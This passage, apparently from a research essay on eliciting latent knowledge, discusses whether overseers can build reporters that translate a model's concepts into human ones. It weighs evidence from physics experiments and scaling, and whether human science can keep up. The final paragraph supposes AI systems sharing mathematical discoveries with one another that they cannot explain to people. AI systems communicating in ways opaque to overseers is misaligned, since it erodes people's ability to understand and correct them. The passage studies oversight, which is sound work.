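In the first row, failure divides the odds that a method works by 4, while success multiplies them by only 1.5. In the second row, failure divides the odds by 1.5 and success still multiplies them by 1.5, so failure is no longer stronger evidence than success. The factor for success is the same in both rows because the peculiarities affect good and bad methods equally.

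A method's failure on physics is therefore strong evidence against it only once researchers know why it failed. The bins in the orbit experiments caused one such failure, and Liu and colleagues removed them. If a method still fails after researchers have removed such causes, its supporters need to explain why it would do better on a harder problem.

### If the general problem is milder than it looks

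ARC looks for methods that work in the worst case, but overseers might not need a method that strong. Mismatches between human and model concepts may be bounded in practice, because language models learn from text that people wrote and may pick up many human concepts from it. A translator would then stay reasonably short. Overseers also need answers to only a limited list of questions, so the translator doesn't have to cover everything the model represents.

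This could be true of today's models but not of later ones, because a forecaster with unlimited computing power would not need human concepts. Somewhere between current systems and that limit, the most efficient concepts may begin to diverge from human ones, and the question is whether this happens before or after systems become dangerous. Evidence that concepts become more familiar as models get larger would be encouraging, but the trend could reverse. Physics experiments could look for such a reversal by giving predictors of the same system more and more computing power.

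The other possibility is that people with AI assistants could use modest extra resources to learn, through science, whatever a model has learned. They could then label the difficult cases themselves, and a trained reporter would only save them time and money. This seems most plausible for a new physical theory, where Christiano and colleagues expect science to do best.

However, prominent uses of AI in physics have been moving away from explanation. According to Shalyt and colleagues, early programs searched for explicit equations, while the best-known recent successes, such as the weather model GraphCast and the protein model AlphaFold, predict accurately without supplying a theory. They attribute the change to human incentives and practical choices, so it could reverse. They also consider whether AI systems might make discoveries in new kinds of mathematics that the systems can share with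 one another but cannot explain to people. Trying to understand these discoveries might then only slow progress, and a developer in a race would be tempted to skip that work even if it had the resources to do it.
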